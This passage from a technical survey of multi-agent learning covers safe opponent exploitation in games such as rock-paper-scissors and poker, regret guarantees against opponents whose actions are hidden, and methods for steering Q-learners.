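A win scores 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. Suppose the opponent plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Paper then scores 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4 on average, rock scores 0 and scissors scores −1/4. If the agent plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities $x_r$, $x_p$ and $x_s$, its average score is $(x_p - x_s)/4$.

The maximin strategy plays each action a third of the time and gains nothing. Now let the agent accept a worst-case average loss of $w$. Its strategy must meet three conditions, one for each action that a hostile opponent might play:

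$$x_s - x_p \le w \ \text{(rock)}, \qquad x_r - x_s \le w \ \text{(paper)}, \qquad x_p - x_r \le w \ \text{(scissors)}.$$

Adding the last two gives $x_p - x_s \le 2w$, so the gain is at most $w/2$. The agent reaches this limit by playing rock a third of the time and moving a probability of $w$ from scissors to paper. At $w = 1/3$ it has no scissors left to move. Beyond that point, extra paper has to come from rock, which was the agent's protection against scissors. The best strategy then has $x_s = 0$ and $x_p = (1+w)/2$, so the complete curve is

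$$g(w) = \begin{cases} w/2 & \text{if } w \le 1/3,\\ (1+w)/8 & \text{if } 1/3 \le w \le 1. \end{cases}$$

A simpler method is to play the best response, paper, in a fraction $w$ of rounds and the maximin strategy in the rest. This has the same worst-case loss but earns only $w/4$.

| Accepted loss $w$ | Rock, paper, scissors (%) | Best gain | Gain from simple mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33, 33, 33 | 0 | 0 |
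| 0.1 | 33, 43, 23 | 0.050 | 0.025 |
| 1/3 | 33, 67, 0 | 0.167 | 0.083 |
| 2/3 | 17, 83, 0 | 0.208 | 0.167 |
| 1 | 0, 100, 0 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

The first third of the risk yields two thirds of the possible gain, and each unit of risk after that yields only a quarter as much. Simple mixing does worse because it raises the probability of paper by lowering rock and scissors equally, although scissors is the action that loses to this opponent.

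The trade-off is not this favorable in every game. In matching pennies, an agent can only move toward heads or toward tails, so simple mixing is the best it can do. Against an opponent that plays heads three quarters of the time, the agent gains half a unit for each unit it risks, however much it risks. *Safe Exploitative Play with Untrusted Type Beliefs* (2024) states the limit for this game in terms of payoff missed compared with a best response. A strategy that misses at most $1-\lambda$ when its belief about the opponent is right must miss at least $1+\lambda$ in the worst case when the belief is wrong.

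### Restricted Nash responses

The agent can choose a point on the curve according to how far it trusts its model of the opponent. Suppose that the opponent follows the model with probability $c$ and otherwise plays whatever hurts the agent most. The agent then maximises $c\,g(w) - (1-c)\,w$. In the example, it should play the maximin strategy if $c$ is below 2/3, rock a third of the time and paper two thirds if $c$ is between 2/3 and 8/9, and paper every time if $c$ is above 8/9.

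*Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* (Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling, 2007) turned this idea into a practical method for large games. The method adds a hidden chance event to the start of the game that, with probability $c$, forces the opponent to use the model's strategy. Otherwise the opponent can play freely. The agent's strategy in a Nash equilibrium of this modified game is called a restricted Nash response. At $c = 0$ it is an equilibrium strategy of the original game, and at $c = 1$ it is a best response to the model.

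Johanson and colleagues proved that every restricted Nash response lies on the trade-off curve. If another strategy earned more against the model without being more exploitable, it would also earn more in the modified game, so the restricted Nash response couldn't have been part of an equilibrium. The method is practical because any program that can solve the original game can also solve the modified one. An earlier method, which searched directly for the best response among strategies with a limited worst-case loss, had been practical only in rock-paper-scissors.

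### The curve in Texas hold'em

Their test game was two-player limit Texas hold'em, in which each player has two private cards, shares five public ones and can raise only by fixed amounts. The full game has about $9.17 \times 10^{17}$ states, so the researchers grouped similar hands together to reduce it to about 6.45 billion. They built each opponent model from records of the program's play, typically five million hands against a trivial player that called or raised at random. A restricted response then took less than a day to compute on one processor.

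They measured winnings in millibets (thousandths of the basic bet) per hand. A player that always folds loses 750. For two of the opponents, PsOpti4 and A80, they varied $c$ and plotted the response's winnings against its exploitability. Both curves rise steeply and then flatten, as in rock-paper-scissors. The pure best response to PsOpti4, at the far end of its curve, won about 250 millibets from the model but could lose more than 7,000, over nine times as much as a player that always folds.

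For the main comparison, Johanson and colleagues set $c$ separately for each opponent so that the response's exploitability was close to 100. They then played the strategies in the full game against all seven opponents and a near-equilibrium program. In the table, the first three columns of results show winnings from the opponent named in the row. The last two show each counter-strategy's worst result against any of the eight programs.

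| Opponent | Near-equilibrium program | Best response | Restricted response | Best response, worst match | Restricted response, worst match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | 36 | 137 | 85 | −231 | −23 |
| PsOpti6 | 123 | 330 | 234 | −97 | −28 |
| A60 | 93 | 2,170 | 582 | −701 | −45 |
| A80 | 41 | 1,048 | 293 | −557 | −29 |
| S1239 | 70 | 106 | 111 | −89 | −20 |
| S1399 | 68 | 118 | 112 | −109 | −24 |
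| S2298 | 17 | 33 | 31 | −50 | −11 |

Against PsOpti4, the restricted response won 62% as much as the best response and was about one-seventieth as exploitable. Against the last three opponents, which were close to equilibrium, it won almost as much as the best response. Playing safely reduced winnings the most against the two weakest opponents, A60 and A80, where the restricted response won only a little over a quarter as much as the best response.

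The best responses did badly whenever the model was wrong. A60 is a very weak program, yet it beat every best response except the one computed against it. S1239 and S1399 came from the same method and differed only in how long it had run, but the best response to S1399 won 75 from S1239, compared with 106 for the best response to S1239 itself. For the restricted responses, the same mismatch reduced winnings by only 6.

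A restricted response still helps only if the agent computes it against roughly the right opponent. The near-equilibrium program won an average of 56 across all eight programs, and three of the seven restricted responses won less than that. The response computed against A60 had the highest average, 78, but without its 582 against A60 it averaged about 7.

An agent that doesn't know its opponent has to find the right response during play. Johanson and colleagues built a player that chose among four counter-strategies based on how well each had been doing. They tested it in 1,000-hand matches against two programs that weren't used to compute the counter-strategies. The player won more than the near-equilibrium program when it used restricted responses, but did poorly when it used pure best responses.

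### Risking only what the opponent has given away

A restricted response has a small expected loss in the worst case. *Safe Opponent Exploitation* (Ganzfried and Sandholm, 2015) showed that an agent can sometimes exploit an opponent without risking any expected loss over a whole match. Ganzfried and Sandholm had previously conjectured that this was impossible, according to *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023).

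An agent can exploit an opponent safely only if the opponent makes a mistake that Ganzfried and Sandholm call a gift. An opponent's strategy is a gift if the agent has an equilibrium strategy to which it is not a best response. By playing that equilibrium strategy, the agent earns more than the value of the game, $v$, without risk, and can stake the surplus later.

In a repeated matrix game, the agent keeps a running total $k$ of its surplus, starting at 0. In round $t$, it picks the strategy $\sigma_t$ that earns the most against its model of the opponent, among those whose worst-case loss is at most $k_t$. After seeing the opponent's action $a_t$, it updates the total:

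$$k_{t+1} = k_t + u(\sigma_t, a_t) - v,$$

where $u$ is the agent's expected payoff. Since the strategy can't fall more than $k_t$ below $v$, the total never becomes negative. The agent's expected payoff over $T$ rounds is therefore at least $Tv$, even if its model is completely wrong.

This rule is known as RWYWE, short for "risk what you've won in expectation". Another of Ganzfried and Sandholm's algorithms, BEFEWP, plays a full best response only once the accumulated gifts cover its worst-case loss. Until then, it plays the equilibrium strategy that does best against its model of the opponent. If a game has several equilibrium strategies, choosing among them this way can exploit the opponent without risking the security level.

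Suppose rock-paper-scissors has a fourth action that lets the opponent make a gift by forfeiting the round, which gives the agent 1. The agent starts with the maximin strategy. If the opponent forfeits once, $k$ rises to 1, and the agent can safely play paper with certainty in the next round. If the opponent then plays rock, $k$ rises to 2 and the agent can play paper again. If the opponent plays scissors instead, $k$ falls to 0 and the agent returns to maximin.

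The surplus must be an expected one. An agent that plays the maximin strategy against rock wins a third of the time, but only by luck, and it loses just as often. If it counted lucky wins as gifts, an opponent could play normally until the agent started taking risks and then exploit them, which would push the agent's expected total below $Tv$.

### Why ordinary rock-paper-scissors has no gifts

Without the forfeit option, rock-paper-scissors has a single equilibrium strategy for the agent, and every opponent action earns exactly 0 against it. An agent could exploit an opponent that plays rock half the time, but the opponent's mistake gains the agent nothing while it plays the equilibrium strategy. The running total therefore stays at 0, and the agent has to play the maximin strategy forever.

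No cleverer rule can avoid this. In the first round in which an agent departs from the maximin strategy, a hostile opponent could choose the reply that makes the agent lose on average, then play its own equilibrium strategy from then on. The agent could then never earn more than 0 per round on average, so it couldn't recover the loss. For the same reason, matching pennies has no gifts.

An agent in such a game has to set its own allowance for losses. Jeary and Turrini describe an earlier algorithm by Peter McCracken and Michael Bowling that adds a small amount to the running total each round, for example $\beta/t$ in round $t$. With $\beta = 1$, these additions come to about 7.5 over 1,000 rounds, so the agent can lose at most 0.0075 per round on average. The guarantee approaches $v$ only as the match gets longer, which Jeary and Turrini consider the method's main weakness for matches of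 fixed length.

Even with a small allowance, an agent can win a lot, because it can also risk its winnings. Suppose it starts with an allowance of 10 against the rock-heavy opponent and plays paper until the total reaches 0. The total goes up by 1 half the time and down by 1 a quarter of the time, so the probability that it ever runs out is $(1/2)^{10}$, or about 0.1%. Over 1,000 rounds, the agent expects to win about 250. In the worst case it loses 10, or 0.01 per round. If it had to limit its risk to 0.01 in each round separately, its expected gain on the curve would be only 0.005 per round, or 5 in total.

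This calculation assumes that the agent already knows the opponent's habit and that the opponent doesn't change it. As with M-Qubed's loss limit, discounting increases the loss from the allowance.

### Approximate equilibria and hidden cards

Poker has many gifts, such as folding an unbeatable hand, which loses money against any sensible strategy. But large poker games present two other difficulties.

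The first is that Ganzfried and Sandholm's algorithms need at least one exact equilibrium strategy, and a program for a large game usually has only an approximate one. Jeary and Turrini therefore replace $v$ in the update with the worst-case payoff of the agent's own starting strategy. The agent may exploit its opponent as long as its payoff never falls below that amount. They adapted three of the earlier algorithms in this way and found that the algorithms gained from the change in simplified forms of poker.

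The lower benchmark also creates new gifts. If an agent's starting strategy in rock-paper-scissors can lose up to 0.03 per round, then an opponent that doesn't take the 0.03 has given the agent a gift of that size. The agent can risk that amount, but its guarantee is now −0.03 per round instead of 0. *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* also loosens the standard, on the grounds that strategies not meant to exploit anyone can be exploitable too.

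The second difficulty is that a player who folds usually doesn't show its cards, so the agent can't tell whether the fold was a gift. Jeary and Turrini's algorithm assumes that the agent sees the opponent's cards after every hand. *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* (2026) studies how much an agent can learn about this concealed behaviour without giving up its guaranteed payoff.

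### Checking a strategy before playing it

When an agent uses a model of its opponent to exploit it, the agent's safety depends on the procedure that limits the exploitation. Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, separate the safety check from exploitation by calculating the worst-case loss of each finished strategy before the agent plays it. Their agent works in three stages.

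1. It plays an equilibrium strategy and counts the opponent's actions in groups of similar situations. It treats a frequency as a weakness only when a confidence interval places it clearly away from the equilibrium frequency. The model then contains the smallest deviation consistent with the data.
2. It computes restricted responses to this model at several levels of trust, from 0 to 0.9. Unlike Johanson and colleagues, who fix the opponent's strategy for a whole hand, it mixes the model with free play at each decision.
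3. For each response, it computes the best reply an opponent could make in the original game. If the expected loss is within a set budget, the agent may play the response. Otherwise it falls back to a lower level.

A wrong model can therefore make the agent miss gains, but it can't make the expected loss exceed the budget. The main tests used Leduc hold'em, a poker game with 288 distinct decision situations, and set the budget at 0.15 chips per hand. Of the 24 scripted opponents, half made one or two blatant errors and half deviated slightly throughout. Each match lasted 800 hands, and the gains below are averages over the last 160.

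| Method | Gain per hand | Opponents exploited | Largest possible loss per hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full best response after a gain is confirmed | 0.034 | 11 of 24 | Not certified |
| Best response in half the hands, equilibrium in the rest | 0.227 | 13 of 24 | 2.04 |
| Restricted response at a fixed level of 0.5 | 0.193 | 13 of 24 | 0.143 |
| Li and Huang's method | 0.209 | 13 of 24 | 0.150 |
| Exact best response, opponent known | 1.169 | 24 of 24 | 6.11 |

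Simple mixing is much more dangerous in poker than in rock-paper-scissors. It earned slightly more than Li and Huang's method but risked almost 14 times the budget. The best response to a player close to equilibrium tends to be an extreme strategy, so a mixture that plays it half the time is still very exploitable.

Most of the benefit came from the restricted response itself. With a fixed level of 0.5, it earned nearly as much and stayed within the budget, though the method did not guarantee this. In a smaller test on six opponents, a fixed level of 0.7 exceeded the budget by 65%. Both safe methods earned less than a fifth of what an agent could have earned by knowing the opponent exactly.

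Li and Huang also tested opponents that adapt. One recomputed its best reply whenever the agent changed its strategy. With a budget, the agent lost at most 0.063 chips to this opponent in any hand, compared with an average of 1.79 per hand without one. Another opponent played weakly to draw a response from the agent, then exploited that response. It gained 0.009 chips per hand, compared with 1.25 when the agent had no budget.

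The agent needed many hands to confirm slight weaknesses. Detecting a change in frequency from 10% to 28% takes about 1,000 observations, and 800 hands provide only tens of observations for each group of situations. Of the 12 opponents with slight deviations, the agent exploited one after 800 hands, five after 2,400 and seven after 5,000. In a larger version of Leduc, it earned nothing in 800 hands from three opponents that could each be exploited for at least 1.30 chips per hand, because their blunders came up too rarely.

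The budget also applies to each hand separately. A hostile opponent could in principle take 0.15 chips per hand, or 120 over 800 hands, while Ganzfried and Sandholm's rule allows no expected loss over the match. The exact check is possible only in games small enough to search completely. In larger games, researchers must rely on trained challengers, as in the Atari tests.

Other recent work relies more on learning. *StratFormer* (2026) first trains a model to imitate an equilibrium strategy for Leduc hold'em, then adapts it to particular kinds of opponent. Li and Huang object that the risk such exploiters take depends on the accuracy of what they have learned. *SafeAdapt-Poker* (2026) sets a budget for adapting to opponents that change their strategy.

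### From choosing a strategy to setting a target

All of these methods choose strategies for two-player zero-sum games rather than define Q-learning targets, and most need the rules of the game in advance. Games that are not zero-sum have no single value $v$ to protect. *Safe Equilibrium* (Ganzfried, 2022) extends the idea to them by assuming that opponents act rationally with a given probability and arbitrarily otherwise.

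The restricted response does suggest a target between best response and maximin. If $m(a_{-i})$ is the agent's estimate of how often the others take each joint action in the next state, the target can use

$$V_i(s') = \max_{\pi}\Big[\,c\sum_{a_i,\,a_{-i}} \pi(a_i)\,m(a_{-i})\,Q_i(s',a_i,a_{-i}) + (1-c)\min_{a_{-i}}\sum_{a_i}\pi(a_i)\,Q_i(s',a_i,a_{-i})\Big].$$

With $c = 0$ this is the maximin target, and with $c = 1$ it is the value of a best response to the estimate. A linear program can still find it. By the same argument as for max and maximin, the update is a contraction as long as the estimate $m$ stays fixed. (The risk-averse equilibria described earlier also lie between best response and maximin.)

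At the bottleneck, with a partner that yields three times in four, yielding is worth $1 + 1.5c$ and pushing is worth $3c$, so the agent yields when $c$ is below 2/3 and pushes when $c$ is above 2/3. With $c = 0.5$ the value is 1.75, compared with a maximin value of 1 and a best-response value of 3.

*Balancing Safety and Exploitability in Opponent Modeling*, by Wang, Boularias and colleagues, describes an agent that keeps a set of strategies that contains the opponent's real one with high probability. The agent becomes less cautious as observations narrow the set. The paper applies this method to matrix games and to stochastic games with a fixed number of stages. The agent's expected payoff is above its maximin value with high probability. This guarantee is weaker than Ganzfried and Sandholm's because it can fail if the opponent's real strategy lies outside the set.

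In a game with many states, small risks add up, just as small errors in a Foe-Q table do. With a discount factor of 0.9, accepting a loss of 0.1 in every stage game can reduce the agent's discounted return by a full point. A running total like $k$ would avoid this by basing each new risk on what the agent has already gained, but its policy would then depend on the history of play as well as the current state.

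## An opponent whose actions are hidden: what can be guaranteed

The poker methods limit an agent's losses by using known rules, but a learner often has much less information. A radio transmitter that shares a channel with others detects when its own messages fail, but it may never observe the other transmitters' actions. It therefore can't fill in a joint-action table, so it can't run minimax-Q or Nash-Q. The guarantees it can still provide depend on the standard it has to meet.

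### Regret and its two yardsticks

Suppose the learner plays a zero-sum Markov game for $K$ episodes of $H$ turns each, with rewards between 0 and 1 and no discounting. Before episode $k$, the learner commits to a policy $\mu^k$ and the opponent to a policy $\nu^k$, which can differ arbitrarily from its previous one. On each turn the learner sees the state and its own reward, but not the opponent's action. Let $V^{\mu,\nu}$ be the learner's expected total reward in an episode when the learner plays $\mu$ and the opponent plays $\nu$.

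Regret is the amount by which the learner's earnings fall short of a benchmark over all $K$ episodes. The stronger benchmark is the best fixed policy in hindsight, the one that would have earned the most against the policies the opponent actually played:

$$\max_{\mu}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(V^{\mu,\nu^k}-V^{\mu^k,\nu^k}\big).$$

Researchers call this external regret. The weaker benchmark is the security level $V^*$:

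$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(V^*-V^{\mu^k,\nu^k}\big).$$

If regret grows more slowly than $K$, the average shortfall per episode shrinks toward zero. Ignoring constants, the average shortfall after a million episodes is 0.001 if regret grows as $\sqrt K$ and 0.01 if it grows as $K^{2/3}$.

*Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents* (Liu, Wang and Jin, 2022) illustrates the difference between the security level and the best fixed strategy in hindsight with an opponent that plays rock in the first half of a rock-paper-scissors match and paper in the second. If a win scores 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1, always playing paper would have earned 0.5 per round, while the security level is 0. In matrix games like this one, known algorithms keep regret low even against the best fixed strategy, but this is much harder in Markov games.

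### A lock that only a lucky guess can open

*Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2020) proves that when the opponent's actions are hidden, no learner can match the best policy in hindsight with a reasonable amount of data. The proof uses a game that works like a combination lock.

1. A secret code has one bit for each of the $H$ turns and never changes. On each turn, the code bit and the current state determine which of the learner's two actions is correct.
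2. Each turn has two possible states, labelled 0 and 1. One of them is on the winning path. Before every episode, the opponent tosses a coin for each turn to decide which.
3. From a state on the path, the correct action leads to the next state on the path. The wrong action leads off it, and nothing leads back.
4. The learner gets the high reward only if it is still on the path at the end.

The labels the learner sees are fair coin tosses whether or not it is on the path, so they give it no information about the code. Only the final reward does, and to get the high one the learner has to guess every bit correctly. With 20 turns there are about a million codes to try. A fixed policy that follows the code would have won every episode, so the external regret of any learner is at least of the order of

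$$\min\big\{\sqrt{2^H K},\;K\big\}.$$

The opponent in this proof chooses its actions by tossing coins and ignores what the learner does, so the result doesn't depend on hostility. A hostile opponent could push the learner off the path on the first turn, so the security level is only the low reward. A learner that never opens the lock therefore has no regret against this weaker benchmark.

Seeing the opponent's actions would help with this lock. Off the path, both of the learner's actions lead to the same state, so a learner that saw how the opponent had set the transitions would notice its first mistake and could work out the code bit by bit. But Liu, Wang and Jin found other games where seeing the actions doesn't help. In one of them, the opponent draws one of $H$ policies at random before each episode. The learner sees every action but doesn't know which policy it is facing, and its regret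 is still at least of the order of $\min\{K,2^H\}/H$.

### Enough data, too much computation

A learner with plenty of data may still be unable to compute a best response. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play* (Bai, Jin and Yu, 2020) studies an opponent with a fixed policy. If that policy depends only on the current state and turn (a Markov policy), the learner faces an ordinary Markov decision process and can find a best response efficiently. If the policy may depend on the history of play, finding a best response is at least as hard as learning parity with noise.

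In the problem of learning parity with noise, you have to find a secret subset of positions in a string of bits. You see random strings and are told whether each has an odd or even number of ones in those positions, but some of the answers are wrong. Cryptographers have built encryption schemes on the belief that no efficient method exists for finding the subset. An opponent can hide the same problem in the way its later actions depend on earlier ones, even in a game with only two states and two actions per player.

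The difficulty remains even if the opponent plays a Markov policy in every episode and never reacts to the learner, as long as it can switch policies between episodes. The same difficulty rules out computing equilibria by having two efficient learners play each other, each keeping its external regret low against any opponent, so that the average of their policies approaches a Nash equilibrium.

Liu, Wang and Jin proved a stronger result. Even if the learner knows the rules, knows the opponent's short list of Markov policies and is told after each episode which one the opponent used, no efficient algorithm achieves low external regret unless randomised algorithms can efficiently solve every problem in the class NP. They conclude that an algorithm in the style of Q-learning is unlikely to succeed unless its updates solve a very hard problem. Max, Nash and maximin targets in a zero-sum game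 require at most a linear program, so switching among them won't be enough.

### What makes the stronger yardstick attainable

A learner with unlimited computing time can match the best policy in hindsight if the opponent reveals its whole policy after each episode. The policy gives much more information than the opponent's actions, because it also covers states that play never reached.

Liu, Wang and Jin's algorithm for this case gives a weight to each policy in a comparison set. After an episode, it uses the opponent's revealed policy and its current model of the game to estimate what each policy in the set would have earned, adding a bonus where data are scarce. It then raises the weights of the better policies exponentially and draws its next policy according to the weights. Regret grows as $\sqrt K$ and depends on the number of policies only through its logarithm, so the comparison set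 can include every deterministic Markov policy. But with ten states, ten turns and two actions, there are $2^{100}$ such policies, far too many to list.

The comparison set can also include policies that depend on history, if the opponent uses only a few different policies. Without that limit, the benchmark becomes unreasonable. Suppose the learner earns 1 only by matching the opponent's last action, and the opponent chooses randomly between two actions on every turn, drawing a new sequence for each episode. No learner can beat an average of one half. With 21 turns per episode, there are about a million possible sequences for the opponent's first 20 actions, so the opponent will rarely repeat one in 1,000 episodes. A policy chosen in hindsight can use those first 20 actions to identify nearly every episode and match the last action. The learner's regret is then close to 500, even if it plays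 as well as possible.

### Approaching the security level without seeing actions

A learner can meet the weaker benchmark against any opponent. Tian and colleagues proved this for V-ol, a version of V-learning, which stores a value for each state and turn instead of Q-values.

1. Every value starts at $H$, the most an episode can pay, and all actions start out equally likely.
2. After each turn, the learner moves the value of the state it has just left toward its reward, plus the value of the next state, plus an exploration bonus.
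3. It charges the action it took with a loss, which is $H$ minus the reward and the next state's value. It divides this loss by roughly the probability with which it chose the action, to make up for the times it didn't try it.
4. It resets its action probabilities in that state, making actions with larger average losses exponentially less likely.

The original V-learning, designed for self-play, may fail here because old observations carry too much weight when the opponent changes. On the $t$-th visit to a state, V-ol therefore uses a learning rate of

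$$\alpha_t=\frac{GH+1}{GH+t},$$

where $G=1$ gives the original algorithm and a larger $G$ favours recent experience. Leaving out logarithms and a small fixed term, regret with $S$ states per turn and $A$ actions is at most of the order of

$$\sqrt{G H^5 S A K} + \frac{KH}{G}.$$

The first term comes from noise and the second from reacting slowly. With $G=1$, the second term grows in proportion to $K$, so the guarantee is useless. The best $G$ makes both terms grow as $K^{2/3}$. For a million episodes of a game with five turns, ten states per turn and three actions, the best $G$ is about 6.4. The 1,000th visit to a state then gets a weight of 3.2%, compared with 0.6% when $G=1$.

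The bound does not depend on the opponent's number of actions, so the learner can treat any number of other agents as a single opponent, whatever their interests. If the learner can see the others' actions, a Q-learning algorithm that Tian and colleagues also analyse lowers the rate to $\sqrt K$, but its bound grows with the number of joint actions.

V-ol often gets more reward than it is guaranteed. Its values track the rewards the learner has been getting against the opponent's actual play, so when the opponent is consistently weak, both the values and the learner's rewards rise above the security level. A fixed maximin policy does not tend to gain from a weak opponent in this way.

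### The results of 2026

*Online Learning for Uninformed Markov Games* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, February 2026) proposes a benchmark between the security level and the best fixed policy in hindsight. It assumes the worst opponent that, in each state, chooses only among the policies the real opponent used there at some point in the $K$ episodes. In the rock-then-paper match, the best mixture against an opponent limited to rock and paper is two thirds paper and one third scissors, which guarantees an expected payoff of 1/3. This lies between the security level of 0 and the 0.5 from the best fixed action. If the opponent never changes its policy, the benchmark equals the value of the best policy in hindsight.

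Their algorithm restarts V-learning when it detects that the opponent has changed. If the opponent switches policies $L$ times, regret by the new measure grows at most as $\sqrt{LK}$, and in the worst case as $K^{2/3}$. *Near-Optimal √K-Regret for Online Learning in Uninformed Markov Games* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, November 2026) shows why this kind of V-learning cannot improve on $K^{2/3}$. Suppose the value of a later state is 1 in the first 990,000 of a million episodes and 0 in the last 10,000. Its average is still 0.99 at the end, so the learner's decisions earlier in the episode rely on a value that is off by 0.99. Giving more weight to recent episodes shortens the delay but makes the estimates noisier. If the estimates effectively use the last $W$ episodes, the delay adds about $W$ to the regret and the noise adds about $K/\sqrt W$, so the best compromise is $W=K^{2/3}$.

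The November algorithm achieves a $\sqrt K$ rate against any opponent. It keeps many candidate value tables, each with its own policy, and shifts weight away from tables whose entry for a state is too high given the reward and the same table's entry for the next state. In each state it mixes the candidates' policies in proportions chosen to keep its local estimates consistent with the total rewards from whole episodes. For the game with five turns above, the number of candidate tables has more than 250 digits, so nobody can run the algorithm as it stands. Whether an efficient algorithm can match its rate is an open question.

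Despite its faster rate, the new bound is also larger at first. Ignoring constants and logarithms, V-ol's bound on the shortfall per episode in that game is 0.78 after a million episodes and 0.08 after a billion, while the new bound is 0.97 and 0.03.

| Benchmark | What the learner sees besides states and its own rewards | Opponent | Regret | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best fixed policy | Nothing | Any | At least $\min\{\sqrt{2^HK},K\}$ | Tian and colleagues |
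| Best fixed policy | Actions | Draws from $H$ Markov policies | At least $\min\{K,2^H\}/H$ | Liu, Wang and Jin |
| Best Markov policy | Whole policy, after each episode | Any | $\sqrt K$, hard to compute | Liu, Wang and Jin |
| Best history-dependent policy | Whole policy, after each episode | Few policies | $\sqrt K$, hard to compute | Liu, Wang and Jin |
| Best history-dependent policy | Whole policy, after each episode | Many Markov policies | At least $\min\{K,2^H\}$ | Liu, Wang and Jin |
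| Best fixed policy | Nothing | One fixed Markov policy | $\sqrt K$ | Liu, Luo and colleagues, February |
| Worst opponent on record | Nothing | $L$ policy switches | $\sqrt{LK}$ | Liu, Luo and colleagues, February |
| Worst opponent on record | Nothing | Any | $K^{2/3}$ | Liu, Luo and colleagues, February |
| Worst opponent on record | Nothing | Any | $\sqrt K$, exponential computation | Liu, Luo and colleagues, November |
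| Security level | Nothing | Any | $K^{2/3}$ | Tian and colleagues |
| Security level | Actions | Any | $\sqrt K$ | Tian and colleagues |

(The table shows growth with $K$ and leaves out logarithms and factors that are polynomial in the size of the game.)

Appel and Kosoy had already obtained a $\sqrt K$ rate in 2025, but for an easier benchmark. According to the February paper, their worst-case opponent sees the learner's current action before replying. In rock-paper-scissors such an opponent always wins, so the benchmark is −1, which any play meets.

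### Opponents that react

External regret treats the opponent's actions as fixed, although the opponent might have acted differently if the learner had followed a different policy. For example, a learner that always defects against tit-for-tat gets 1 per round in the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, when it could get 3 by cooperating. It still has no external regret, because defecting was the best reply to every action tit-for-tat actually took.

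*Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (Nguyen-Tang and Arora, 2024) therefore uses policy regret, which compares the learner with the best fixed policy, *given how the opponent would have responded to that policy*. By this measure, the defector's regret is 2 per round. If the opponent always gives the most harmful reply to the learner's current policy, the benchmark is again the security level. If the opponent gives the reply that is best for itself, the benchmark is the Stackelberg value, which is what a leader can earn by announcing its policy first.

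An opponent with unlimited memory can punish the learner forever for its first policy, so policy regret can grow linearly with the number of episodes. Nguyen-Tang and Arora get a rate of $\sqrt K$ by assuming that the opponent has limited memory, responds by a fixed rule, and responds similarly to similar policies. Their learner also sees the opponent's actions. The first two conditions aren't enough without the third, because the rule might treat each policy differently. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) applies policy regret to games where the players can't fully observe the state. There, an opponent that remembers $m$ episodes settles on one response once the learner has repeated a policy $m$ times.

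### Steering a Q-learner

Own-action max needs no more information than V-ol, so ordinary Q-learning can run when opponents' actions are hidden, but its predictability means it guarantees nothing better than the worst payoff in the game. In matching pennies, for example, a Q-learner might always play its highest-valued action and break ties by a fixed rule. An opponent that knows the algorithm can repeat every update, work out the next action and win every round. The learner then gets −1 per round even though it keeps learning, while tossing a coin would secure an average of 0.

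Arslantas, Yuceel and Sayin (2024), in *Strategizing against Q-learners*, measured how much a strategic player can exploit Q-learners. Their Q-learners play repeated matrix games, don't remember the last round and nearly always choose the higher-valued action. The strategic player knows the payoffs and the algorithm and sees all actions, so it can track the learners' Q-values exactly. It treats these values as the state of a Markov decision process, which its own actions help change. It solves this process approximately by dividing the range of each Q-value into 20 or 100 intervals.

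In the prisoner's dilemma, two Q-learners cooperated 95% of the time. When a strategic player replaced one of them, cooperation fell to 60%, because the strategic player got the learner to cooperate while defecting itself. A rough calculation with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0 shows how this can work. If the learner expects 1 from defecting, it keeps cooperating as long as that earns slightly more than 1 on average, so the strategic player has to cooperate only a little over a third of the time. The strategic player then earns nearly 3.67 per round, more than the 3 from mutual cooperation, while the learner gets little more than if it had always defected.

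| Game | Strategic player's payoff (as a Q-learner → strategic) | Each Q-learner's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.104 → 0.205 | Not reported |
| Random zero-sum game | 0.447 → 0.534 | −0.447 → −0.534 |
| Three players, shared interests | 0.159 → 0.240 | 0.159 → 0.240 |
| Three players, opposed interests | −0.147 → −0.081 | 0.147 → 0.081 |

Steering helps the learners when the players' interests agree, since the strategic player can lead them out of a poor joint action they wouldn't leave by themselves. *LOQA* (2024) builds a similar idea into a learning agent. The agent models its opponent as choosing actions by their Q-values, adjusts its own policy to influence those values, and ends up playing much like tit-for-tat.

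Arslantas and colleagues gave their strategic player complete knowledge to set a benchmark, and a real opponent would usually know less. Still, convergence proofs for independent learners guarantee nothing against a strategic opponent. Ozdaglar and colleagues describe learning rules that reach equilibrium in zero-sum games even if the players see no actions but their own and don't know that an opponent exists, but both players have to follow the rules.

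### The case for the maximin value, and its limit in shared games

An efficient algorithm can approach the security level against every opponent, even if it never sees the opponent's actions. It can also approach a somewhat stronger benchmark, the maximin value over only the policies the opponent has actually played. The value of the best fixed policy in hindsight cannot be guaranteed under these conditions, so a learner that aims for it has to assume something about the opponent or observe more of its behavior. The guarantee is a better reason to use the maximin value than the belief that other agents are hostile, which is often false.

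This supports the maximin value as a standard to meet, but gives less support to the maximin update. Minimax-Q can't run without seeing the opponent's actions, while V-ol approaches the same standard without computing a minimum. Regret counts every episode, so it also covers the learning period, which the guarantee for a finished minimax-Q policy leaves out.

In games of shared interest, an agent can reach its security level and still earn much less than it could. Tian and colleagues note that outside two-player zero-sum games, the security level may be lower than the learner's equilibrium payoff. In the climbing game, the two agents' security levels are 1.40 and 0, although both could earn 11. The Foe-Q agents that hid in corners met their security level of 0 but missed 100 that they could have earned with certainty.

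External regret may not show the loss either. When the pot is too heavy for one robot arm, lifting together gives each arm 7, and an arm that lifts alone loses 5. If neither arm ever lifts, staying still is each arm's best reply to the other, so both arms have zero regret by both measures. If the second arm would have joined in after seeing the first one lift, only policy regret includes the missed reward of 7.

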